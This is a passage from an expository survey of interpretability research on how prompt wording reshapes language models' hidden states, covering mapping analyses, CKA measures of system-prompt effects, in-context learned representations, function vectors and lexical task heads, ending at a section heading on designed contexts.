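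The effect of the question grew almost steadily with depth. The squared size of the change was between 0.01 and 1 per cent of the squared size of the original hidden states in the early layers, and between 10 and 100 per cent at the top.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then fitted five kinds of map from the old hidden states to the new ones, each more flexible than the one before:

| Map | What it adds | Keeps the order of the distances? |
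|---|---|---|
| Translation | Moves every item by the same amount | Yes |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | Rotates or reflects the whole set and changes its size | Yes |
| Rigid map with axis scaling | Stretches each axis by its own factor | Not in general |
| Affine map | Mixes the dimensions in any linear way | Not in general |
| Nonlinear map | Bends the space | Not in general |

One map had to serve for every item in a dataset, and the researchers tested it on items they had left out when fitting it. With A and B as the hidden states under the two questions and f as the map, they scored it by

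share of the change explained = 1 − ‖B − f(A)‖² / ‖B − A‖²

Translation explained the most of the change. Together with rotation and uniform scaling, it accounted for "much" of it, though Cheng and Kriegeskorte give no overall percentage. Allowing affine maps added the next largest amount, and bending the space added little.

A map can explain nearly all of a change without capturing how the relations among the points changed, so this does not show that relational structure mostly survives. Suppose the three points in the earlier example are stretched threefold as before and also shifted by 10 along the same axis. Translation alone then explains 99 per cent of the change, although the distances between the points have gone from 1, 1 and 1.41 to 3, 1 and 3.16.

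The distance matrices give more direct evidence. For counting people, an ideal matrix would put photographs of two and three people close together and photographs of two and nine people far apart. Across the models and datasets, the matrix under the new question grew more similar to that question's ideal matrix with depth, and in the top layers it was much more similar to it than the matrix under the old question was. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied their maps to the old hidden states, translation and the rigid map with uniform scaling could not improve the match, because they don't change the order of the distances. Axis scaling improved it somewhat. An affine map came close to the new pattern, and a nonlinear map came slightly closer.

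A map that groups stories by emotion instead of topic has to stretch the directions in which emotion varies more than those in which topic varies. Axis scaling can do this only if those directions lie along the axes, so the advantage of affine maps depends partly on the fitting procedure. Any affine map consists of a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the resulting axes, a second rotation or reflection, and a shift. Only the stretch changes the pattern of distances, so a freely chosen rotation followed by axis scaling could produce the same distances as any affine map. The researchers instead used the rotation that best aligned the two sets, then stretched along the resulting axes. Their result is good evidence that a new question stretches the pattern unevenly, but weaker evidence that mixing dimensions is also necessary.

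The affine map can only stretch and mix what is already in the hidden states, so they must have contained information about emotion even when the question was about topic. This fits the competence view, although a fitted map, like a probe, may use information that the model does not. The selection view predicts the other part of the result, that the question determines which differences become prominent.

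To test the effect on behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the last token's hidden state at a single layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. More flexible maps generally brought the answers closer to those for the new question, though translation alone had a large effect. In one set of examples, the original question was about the capital of France and the new one was how many people were in a picture. After translation, the model answered "two" whatever the picture. With rotation and scaling added, it gave different numbers for different pictures, and many of these matched its answers when the researchers inserted the real hidden state from the counting question, a method called activation patching. Translation seems to have made the model give a count, and rotation and scaling seem to have helped it give the right one. But the later layers could still use the picture,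 so the number may not have come from the map.

In these comparisons, the task changes along with the wording. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tried three paraphrases of a question on each of two models, fitting the maps to a paraphrase and testing them on the original wording. For Llama-3-8B, the maps worked nearly as well as ones fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision, which takes images, they worked nearly as well only in the deeper layers. This suggests that different wordings of a question have much the same effect by the later layers. It doesn't prove that the distances match, because the score gives so much weight to the common shift.

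### Relations that survive stretching

An affine map can change distances, but it keeps straight lines straight and midpoints in the middle. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). The threefold stretch moves (1, 0) to (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) in place, and moves the midpoint to (1.5, 0.5), which is still halfway between them.

Representations of numbers seem to keep at least some of their structure when the task changes. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that different tasks place numbers in different subspaces (sets of directions in the space of hidden states), but that linear maps can largely turn one arrangement into another. Properties such as a number's size and whether it is odd or even lie along separate directions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relations among numbers are stable across tasks. The linear maps alone would not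 guarantee that distances between numbers stay the same, because a linear map can stretch some directions more than others.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) applies a stricter test. Using only additions presented as text, it fits a rotation (or reflection) G that takes the representation of each number y as close as possible to that of y + 1. It then applies G, without refitting, to held-out numbers in all four combinations of two input types and two arithmetic operations. G also captured the step from one number to the next in all four, while a random rotation or no rotation scored near zero. The researchers had first aligned the four sets of representations in orientation, scale and position, so G could carry over only if the sets had similar shapes. They tested only a 22-dimensional part of the hidden state, chosen because it carries the number, and the rest may behave differently.

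The hidden states of ordinary words move less uniformly. In their work on concepts, Hu and colleagues measured how the hidden states of about 1,000 words moved when a neutral phrase ("Thinking of the following concept") was replaced with one about, for example, the feelings a word evokes or a typical situation involving it. A word's movement typically differed from the average direction by 38 to 50 degrees. If every word had moved equally far, a common shift would account for only about 40 to 60 per cent of the squared movement.

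The rest of the movement followed some patterns. Words for concrete things strayed less from the average direction than abstract words, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less far. These correlations were modest, mostly between −0.2 and −0.4. Movements in one model also helped predict movements in another. Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because their relations to one another remain consistent. However, their main comparisons are between different models in the same context. This is evidence that a context moves words similarly in different models, but it doesn't show whether relations within one model stay the same when the context changes.

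### Does a relevant prompt improve the representation?

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, found that adding a prompt relevant to a task did not consistently make a text's representation more useful for that task. They tested toxicity, sentiment, topic and logical inference. They wrote five prompts for each task and five made of random words (such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?"), combined them with texts, and trained probes on the resulting representations. Some relevant prompts made the probe less accurate, and some prompts for other tasks, or made of random words, made it more accurate.

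This is compatible with a prompt stretching the pattern toward the task. A linear probe separates classes with a flat boundary, which can stretch along with the space, so an invertible affine map doesn't change which classes an ideal linear probe could separate. A prompt could therefore make emotion much more prominent without giving the probe any new information.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also used a cluster-based measure that does depend on distances, and found a consistent advantage for relevant prompts only on sentiment. The differences were tiny. For one BERT representation of toxic comments, scores ranged from 96.45 with random words to 96.82 with no prompt. The choice of models probably matters more. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and were not trained to follow instructions, and the researchers warn that the result may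 not hold for larger models that were. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also mostly averaged over many tokens, whereas Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked at the token from which the model begins its answer.

### How many layers a system prompt alters

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to measure how much of a model's processing a system prompt affects. They gave 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 general queries under each of 20 system prompts and also with none. At each layer, they calculated CKA between the hidden states of the same query with and without the system prompt and averaged it over the queries. If the average was below 0.95, they counted the layer as altered. These are the results for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

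| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Be a Shakespearean actor and answer in iambic pentameter | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Subject area | Be a physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | Err on the side of caution | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The larger models showed the same contrast between persona and safety prompts. Persona prompts altered 81.5 per cent of layers in Llama-3.1-70B and 33.0 per cent in Qwen-2.5-72B, while safety prompts altered 9.1 and 5.1 per cent respectively. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average.

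The category names may mislead, because "be a physics professor" also assigns a persona. Most prompts in the persona group differ by requiring an unusual style. Within that group, the Shakespearean actor prompt altered 61 per cent of layers and the kindergarten teacher prompt 36 per cent. So the order in the table may mostly reflect how much each prompt requires the answer to change. The queries included factual recall and creative writing, and safety prompts require no change on most ordinary queries like these, so one would hope for a low figure from a consistent model.

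A low figure also doesn't mean that the prompt had no effect, because CKA ignores shifts. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, the shift was the largest part of the change and could alter the answer by itself. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to identify the type of system prompt from the difference it made to the hidden states. It was right at least 85 per cent of the time at every layer, against 21 per cent by chance. They also found that telling a model it had no restrictions produced almost the same profile of CKA across layers as the safety prompts, with a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the two instructions engage the same pathways, but the profiles can't establish that, because shifts in opposite directions would both leave CKA at 1.

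This kind of CKA also compares only the tokens within each query, so it would miss any change a system prompt made only to how queries relate to each other. Because a query contains few tokens, the ordinary formula probably overstates similarity, and some layers that count as unaltered may have changed considerably.

Usama and Chang justify the CKA threshold of 0.95 by comparing representations under identical prompts, where CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They place the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but the gap is only about 16, (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003, which is still far outside the normal variation. The share of layers counted as altered depends heavily on the threshold, though the ranking of the 14 models hardly changes. The highest share in any model is 54.5 per cent with a threshold of 0.90 and 81.8 per cent with 0.99.

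Across the 17 models, those with a larger share of altered layers tended to show a larger effect on behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The researchers measured this effect by how little wording a model's answers shared under different system prompts. The correlation compares models, so it doesn't show that prompts that alter more of a single model's layers also affect its behaviour more.

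In a more direct test, Usama and Chang replaced the hidden states in the five most altered layers with those recorded without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the amount of code in answers to programming questions more than the same replacement in the five least altered layers did. The result is unsurprising, because replacing a hidden state with a very similar one should do little.

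### When the context supplies a new pattern

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), tested whether a context can impose an arbitrary pattern on familiar words. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", on a four-by-four grid and generated a random walk, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. Llama-3.1-8B received only the sequence of words and had to predict the next one. After 1,400 words, the words' average hidden states had taken on the layout of the grid, at least in the two directions in which they varied most.

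The usual relations among a model's representations can persist when the context supplies new ones. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new circular order, the usual circle from Monday to Sunday still dominated the two main directions of the model's representations, and the new circle appeared in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to predict valid next days in the new order.

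To track how closely the hidden states h fit the layout, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring words i and j

The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. They took this as evidence that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

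*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 conference, offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, a model can predict "bird" the next time it sees "apple", and this is always a valid step. The model does this partly with attention heads that copy information from each word to the next. The previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour, so each word's hidden state picks up some information about its neighbours, and the layout could be a by-product of this copying.

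A ring of ten words shows why. If each word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, every pair is 1.41 apart and the vectors contain no information about the ring. Adding to each word's vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors leaves neighbours 1 apart, words two steps apart 1.58 apart, and all other pairs 1.73 apart. The energy, as a share of the total squared distance between all pairs, falls from 0.22 to 0.09. The post started with random vectors on the four-by-four grid, and a single round of the same mixing made the grid visible.

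The post also tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, which normally reached an accuracy of about 0.90. Switching off the 32 heads that most strongly attend to the previous word reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Switching off the 32 heads that look up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt reduced accuracy to about 0.40 but left the grid in place. So the grid can survive when the model predicts badly, which is hard to explain if the grid produces good predictions. But the simple version of mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since the heads that copy from the previous word are active from the start.

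Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model copies individual steps and infers the overall structure in parallel. They mixed walks from two competing layouts and found both layouts in the hidden states at once, in directions at right angles to each other. When they replaced late-layer hidden states with ones from a walk on a single layout, the model's preference for that layout transferred almost fully.

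How context reshapes representations depends on the kind of text. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that in Gemma-2 models, the path of hidden states from one token to the next straightened over the course of ordinary text and grid walks, but not consistently when the context consisted of worked examples or questions and answers.

### Can a model use the pattern elsewhere?

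In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layout learned from a walk helps a model do anything besides continue the walk. They used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, with words arranged on grids and lines. To check that the models had learned the layout, they correlated distances between hidden states with distances on the grid or line, much as in representational similarity analysis.

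The models could usually predict a valid next word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message and the reply began after it, even though the layout was at least as clear in the hidden states. The pattern had survived, but the models could not use it well. The copying explanation fits this result, because a few formatting tokens separated the last word of the walk from the reply, so the model could no longer just look up what had followed the current token.

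In a second task, the prompt gave a walk and then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it on the grid. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. They got about 40 per cent right on the four-by-four grid for rules of one or two steps, and generally struggled on the other layouts. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among the word's observed neighbours would get 33 per cent. Some models got over 75 per cent when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule itself. The hidden states of the same words also reflected the layout less faithfully in the examples than in the walk, so the pattern had begun to fade within a single context once the text moved on to another task.

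Lepori and colleagues also tried the second task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the four-by-four and five-by-five grid tasks almost perfectly when the prompt described the layout, and they could often recognise from a walk alone that the words formed a grid. The Gemini models therefore struggled mainly to work out the layout precisely enough to use it. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

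## Do different prompts for one task use the same internal mechanism?

"The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" should both lead a model to write "Tokyo". The first prompt describes the task, the second only gives examples of it, and the only word they share is "Japan". Comparing the geometry of hidden states can show whether two such prompts leave a model in similar states, but not which components produced those states. To identify the components, researchers have traced answers back to individual attention heads.

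### A vector that triggers a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of the task itself in models that work from examples. They ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on many correct lists of examples and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers, as in "England: Seoul; Korea: London; Japan:", so that the lists no longer illustrated anything. While the model processed a shuffled list, they replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured

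effect of head a = p(Tokyo | shuffled list, a replaced) − p(Tokyo | shuffled list)

If the probability of "Tokyo" rises from 0.20 to 0.26, the head's effect is 0.06. Todd and colleagues kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across all tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

Adding a function vector to the hidden state of an input with no instruction or examples, such as a country name alone, often made the model do the task. Across six tasks, including naming capitals, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out.

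The vector for capitals is the same for every country, so it can't contain the answer. Later layers must produce "Tokyo", and adding the vector in the last layers had little effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, credits Hendel and colleagues with showing in 2023 that examples create task-specific directions in a model's hidden states. In Nadaf's own experiments, function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, more than 20 layers before the answer became readable in the hidden states.

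Function vectors also work in prompts unlike the ones they came from. Across 20 other input layouts, Todd and colleagues' vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent, though the gain was smaller and varied much more than with the original layout. Nadaf moved vectors between eight wordings of each of 12 tasks in six models. For the tasks on which the vectors worked best, accuracy on a new wording was within 10 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording.

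But Nadaf's wordings all contain a keyword such as "capital", so the receiving prompt already named the task, and the vector may only have reinforced it. Within each model, accuracy on a task with a vector correlated with accuracy without one (0.72 to 0.87). Nadaf also reports the best result over all layers and strengths, and a user of the method would have to find that layer and strength by trial.

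### Instructions and examples rely on different heads

All these vectors came from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, repeated Todd and colleagues' procedure on about 50 tasks, using written instructions instead of examples. They replaced the shuffled lists with unrelated text and instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare inputs from below 20 to above 50 per cent in the best models.

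However, most of the heads were different. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects under instructions, only 7 were also among the top 20 under examples in the two Llama-3.2-3B models, and only 4 in the two Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random sets of 20 from the 8B models' 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average (20 × 20 / 1,024), so an overlap of 4 is about ten times what chance would produce.

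Comparing only the top 20 heads may also make the overlap look smaller than it is. Individual heads had weaker effects with instruction prompts, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that the task depends on more heads. When many heads have similar scores, small measurement errors determine which reach the top 20.

Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from mismatched parts. Vectors that combined heads identified with instructions and outputs recorded from examples usually worked better than the reverse. The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor part when the model works from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful under instructions. Adding both kinds of vector usually worked better than adding only one. This could mean that they carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Davidson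 and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation.

### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a candidate by selecting heads differently. A model's last step turns a hidden state into a score for each token. Researchers can also apply this step to a head's output, which is a list of numbers in the same format as a hidden state. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough translation of the output into words.

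In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of head 25 in layer 16 translates as "cities" and "towns" for both prompts about Japan. It translates as "companies" for a prompt about who makes a product and as "countries" for one about the location of a park. Yang and colleagues call such components lexical task heads. To qualify as one for a given style of prompt, a head must have a word describing the task among its top ten tokens in at least 10 per cent of the prompts. For the capitals task, the accepted words include "city" and "capital".

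Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73 per cent of these heads. Unrelated tasks often had different heads, so the overlap doesn't just come from heads that are active in every prompt. The result for examples is more informative than the result for instructions, because a head could copy the word "city" from "The capital city of Japan is". The list of countries and capitals doesn't contain that word, so the model has to infer the category.

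This finding is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' result because the two methods select different heads. Yang and colleagues found little overlap between the heads they identified and the top 20 function-vector heads.

| | Function-vector heads | Lexical task heads |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers find them | By their effect on the answer | By the words their output translates into |
| Common to instructions and examples | 4 to 7 of the top 20 | 73% on average |
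| Can people read the output? | Often not, even when the vector works well | Yes, by definition |

A readable output might still have no influence on the answer, so Yang and colleagues tested for influence with activation patching. They averaged the outputs of the lexical task heads over prompts about the capitals of many countries, so that the averages carried the task and not a particular capital. They then multiplied the averages by a chosen factor and inserted them while the model processed a bare "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the averages came from examples or from any of several wordings of the instruction.

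As a control, they inserted averages from prompts such as "The currency used in Japan is". Currency and capital questions share some lexical task heads, but the currency averages didn't produce the same gain in naming capitals. Activating these heads, or hinting that the prompt asks for some fact about a country, is therefore not enough to produce that gain.

The inserted signal recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of normal performance, depending on the task. On tasks where it recovered little, other components must account for most of the performance, perhaps function-vector heads or heads whose output doesn't translate into words. The results also depend on the factor by which the signal is multiplied. When the researchers inserted a "Python" signal into a prompt for JavaScript code, a small factor changed nothing, a moderate one made the model write Python 90 per cent of the time, and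 a large one made it repeat the word "Python".

### From "Japan" to "Tokyo", and how the step fails

Besides the lexical task heads, which name the task, Yang and colleagues found retrieval heads, whose outputs translate into facts about the subject. For Japan, these could include "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. So on a prompt about Japan's capital, lexical task heads represent "city", and their signal makes retrieval heads more likely to produce "Tokyo".

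This suggests how a change of wording could lead to a wrong answer. Suppose that without any task signal the model gives "Tokyo" a score of 2 and "Japanese" a score of 3, and that the task heads add 2 × s to the score of "Tokyo", where s is the strength of their activity. With one wording, s is 0.6 and "Tokyo" scores 3.2, so the model answers "Tokyo". With another, s is 0.4 and "Tokyo" scores only 2.8, so the model answers "Japanese". The same heads are active in both cases, and information about the capital is available to the model in both.

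Yang and colleagues have three kinds of evidence for this account. Lexical task heads were more active in prompts that led to correct answers. In 14 of the 17 tasks, adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy along with the number or strength of active heads. And when the researchers inserted a stronger task signal into prompts that had failed, the model answered some of them correctly. The last test is the most direct, but it left out prompts that the model already answered correctly, so it couldn't show whether the stronger signal would make the model fail on some of those.

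A prompt can also activate the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should answer "Dodge", the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. It answered "America". Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so its entry fits both "who made it" and "which country is it from". With ambiguous lists like this one, the heads for the intended task were less active than with clear lists, and the heads for the competing task were more active. The selection view predicts this kind of error, in which the model gives a good answer to a different question.

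### Why small differences can matter

Liu and Chu's upper limit on the effect of rewording applies to any such difference, whichever heads cause it. They derive it from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. For the log-probability of the correct next token, this gives

log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀) = ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ

Here g is the gradient of log p at h₀, which points in the direction in which log p rises fastest, and θ is the angle between g and the change in the hidden state. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden state moves a distance of 10. If it moves along the gradient, log p rises by 1, and the probability becomes 2.7 times as large. If it moves at right angles to the gradient, the probability hardly changes.

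The upper limit leaves out the angle, so it can't distinguish a rewording that weakens the task signal from one that moves the hidden state just as far in a harmless direction. Even so, within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to score higher on a standard measure of prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu also found that typing errors moved the hidden states of Qwen1.5-4B furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms.

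Liu and Chu also made the hidden states of two equivalent prompts identical at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. This confirms that differences between hidden states affect the output, but some reduction was almost inevitable because later layers had less difference to act on. A straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small changes, and the distances they measured in the later layers were large.

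### Relations between words

A shared signal for "capital city" is useful only if the model can also find the relation between Japan and Tokyo. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether the representation of a relation depends on the sentence around it. They took pairs of words that were synonyms, antonyms, a specific term with a more general one ("dog" and "animal"), a general term with a more specific one ("dog" and "beagle"), or unrelated. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected", and trained a probe at each layer to identify the relation. They then tested the probes for Llama 3.1 8B on two new formats:

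| Format | Mean accuracy over layers | Accuracy at the best layer | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 72% | 84% | 72 | 40 |
| "A occurs with B" | 47% | 92% | 48 | 56 |
| "A B" | 55% | 74% | 70 | 53 |

Mean accuracy fell by 25 and 17 percentage points. Diera and Scherp conclude that the signals for relations are mostly independent of the prompt, because accuracy at the best layer was "largely stable". But that accuracy rose by 8 points in one case and fell by 10 in the other, so "largely stable" seems too generous. The best-layer figure may also overstate how well the probe distinguishes relations. If a new format makes the probe at one layer label nearly everything as antonyms, that probe will get nearly all the antonyms right. Choosing the best layer separately for each relation could then give a high average even if no single layer distinguished the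 relations well.

The last two columns give the results of causal tests. Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each relation, they selected the 256 features, out of 32,768, that the probe weighted most heavily. They tested sufficiency by inserting these features into the representations of unrelated pairs and measuring how many percentage points more often the probe detected the relation. They tested necessity by removing the features from pairs that had the relation and measuring how often the probe stopped detecting it. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect.

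These tests add evidence that the same features carry the relation in all three formats. Removing the old features mattered more in the new formats, whereas it should have mattered less if the information had moved to other features. This supports Diera and Scherp's view that the information is still there but the probe has become badly calibrated. A shift common to all the hidden states would have that effect, and re-centring them before applying the probe would test for it. But both tests measure changes in the probe's output, and the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the probe. As Diera and Scherp acknowledge, the tests don't show that the model uses these features when it generates text.

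### Relations introduced by the text

Other relations exist only in the text a model has just read. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies passages in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. To say where Jose lives, a model has to bind "Berlin" to both Jose and the relation "lives in".

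Dai and colleagues numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, which gives "Berlin" the coordinates (2, 2), and looked for directions in the hidden states that predict these numbers. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two main directions arranged the answers in a rough grid, with one row per person and one column per relation. The model uses this grid. Shifting a hidden state by one column lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the neighbouring one. Disturbing the hidden states in random directions had little effect.

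To check whether the columns simply reflect word order, Dai and colleagues reordered the facts about the second and third people, or deleted some of them, but left the first person's facts in place. The grid kept its general shape. Directions learned from the altered passages still accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of the originals, and vice versa. So a column seems to represent a relation introduced earlier, wherever that relation reappears. But the first person's facts always set the order, so the test doesn't show what happens when the whole text is rearranged.

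The grid transferred less well to passages on another subject, where the learned directions often predicted the coordinates poorly until the researchers shifted the hidden states to compensate. Dai and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that the grids have a consistent structure. But their formula calculates a separate shift for each cell, which could align two grids of quite different shapes. Using one shift for the whole grid would be a stricter test. The passages were also synthetic, and their relations were far more regular than those in ordinary prose.

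### Relations without a shared direction

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked whether models represent relations between distant subjects even when no prompt mentions them together. They built a vector for each of 18 terms for water, such as "icy water" and "steam", and for temperatures in degrees Celsius. Each vector was the average hidden state over texts that express the concept minus the average over texts that don't. None of the texts mentioned both water and a numerical temperature.

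They then compared changes within each subject, such as the step from "icy water" to "boiling water" and the corresponding step from 1 °C to 100 °C. In Gemma-2-2b, corresponding steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction. But when two steps between water terms were similar, the corresponding temperature steps tended to be similar too, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the terms still gave an average correlation of 0.31, because any two steps that share an endpoint are somewhat alike.

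Three metaphors, including argument as war, also showed a matching arrangement, although the texts used words like "attack" only in their literal sense. The results were similar in two models with 32 billion parameters. The results were less clear for professions, where, for example, a doctor's patient corresponds to a lawyer's client. Only 2 of 10 pairs of professions matched better than chance, and an average of 0.5 would be expected to do so by luck.

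Cowley and colleagues conclude that important relations are a lasting property of a model's representations. Their method supports this only for averages, because each vector averages dozens of texts, which removes the effects of any one context. A single prompt could still distort these relations. There is also no evidence yet that the models use them to answer questions.

### How much of a stable core?

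The repaired prompts are the best evidence here for the competence view. Yang and colleagues strengthened the model's signal for the task without giving it the answer, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. But the shared part of the mechanism represents which task to do, and the prompt's wording still affects how strong that representation is. This fits the selection view at least as well. The activity of task heads could correspond to the weights on tasks in the hidden-variable model, though nobody has shown that it follows Bayes' rule. The function-vector heads still support the prompt view, since most of them differ between instructions and examples.

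The tasks are also unusually well suited to finding shared parts, because each can be described in a word or two and usually has a one-word answer. A task like "advise this patient sensibly" has no obvious word for a head to produce. Even in the code experiment, the signal only selected the programming language. Facts such as capitals also don't vary with the purpose of a text, so a common mechanism for recalling them is weak evidence that a model's choices between countries or lives have a common source.

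Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also found shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B, so the result isn't limited to the smallest models. None of the studies examined the internals of the leading commercial models.

If the strength of the task signal determines whether a prompt works, measuring it should also reveal bad wordings before the model answers. Cao and colleagues' classifier, which used hidden states as a whole, did little better than chance at identifying them. Measuring only the task heads, on wordings not used to find those heads, would be a good test of Yang and colleagues' account.

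## Can a designed context make behaviour more stable?

Yang and colleagues repaired some failing prompts by strengthening a signal inside the model. Most users can't do that, but they can add text to the model's context, such as a set of principles, a persona or a more explicit instruction. To judge whether the added text helps, we need a definition of stability that doesn't count a model as stable if it fails every time.

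### What counts as stabilising

Suppose a model answers a question correctly at different rates under five formulations, and two added texts each make the rate the same under all five:

| Added text | Success rates | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| Design 1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Design 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

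A designed context stabilises behaviour if it lowers the variance across formulations without lowering quality. Both designs lower the variance, but only design 1 does so without lowering quality. When a question has no right answer, as with preferences, quality has to mean something other than correctness, such as how close the model's choices are to those it normally makes or to those its developer wants.

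Even design 1 does not reduce the chance of a wrong answer for someone who picks a wording at random, because the mean success rate, m, is 0.7 with or without it. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single outcome is m(1 − m), which is 0.21 in both cases. Without the design, 0.032 of that variance comes from wording and the rest from chance, while with it, all 0.21 comes from chance. The benefit is that a test of one wording now predicts the success rate for the others. People who happen to use a bad wording also gain (from 0.5 to 0.7), while those who use a good one lose (from 0.9 to 0.7).

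An experiment on a designed context needs at least three controls. The first is unrelated text of the same length, because any extra text can change a model's answers. The second is a set of paraphrases of the designed context, because if it works in only one wording, the answers are now sensitive to the context's wording instead of the question's. The third is a set of questions that weren't used to write the context. Errica and colleagues' test of their added sentence about dates lacked this third control.

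### Principles as a regulariser

One optimistic hypothesis is that a fixed, coherent set of principles in the system prompt can make a model's answers more stable. The principles would narrow how the model can interpret a question, so rewording, pressure from the user or contradictory information would change the answer less. They would work somewhat like a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a model from fitting noise during training, but would act while the model is running.

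On the selection view, principles placed before the question could make behaviour more stable by giving the intended task more weight however the question is worded, as worked examples do. For example, a principle about how to handle conflicting information settles in advance a choice that might otherwise depend on the question's wording.

One way to state the hypothesis uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With Y as the answer, X as the question and C as the principles, it says that

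H(Y | X, C) < H(Y | X)

Some designed contexts, such as an instruction to consider every side, could make the answer less certain. The theorem that extra information can't increase entropy on average doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all the values C could take, and a designed context is one particular text.

Low entropy also doesn't guarantee consistency. A model could answer "emergency" with certainty under three wordings and "routine" with certainty under two others. The entropy would be zero for every wording, although the wording decided the answer. A better measure compares the answer probabilities under an original wording x and its rewordings x′:

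R = average over x′ of Σ_y P(y | x, C) ln [P(y | x, C) / P(y | x′, C)]

If the probability of "emergency" is 0.9 under the original wording and 0.5 under a rewording, R is 0.37. If the principles change these to 0.8 and 0.7, R falls to 0.03. A test has to measure quality alongside R, and it should compare the principles with an ordinary instruction of the same length to find out whether their structure adds anything.

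### Small studies of structured and relational contexts

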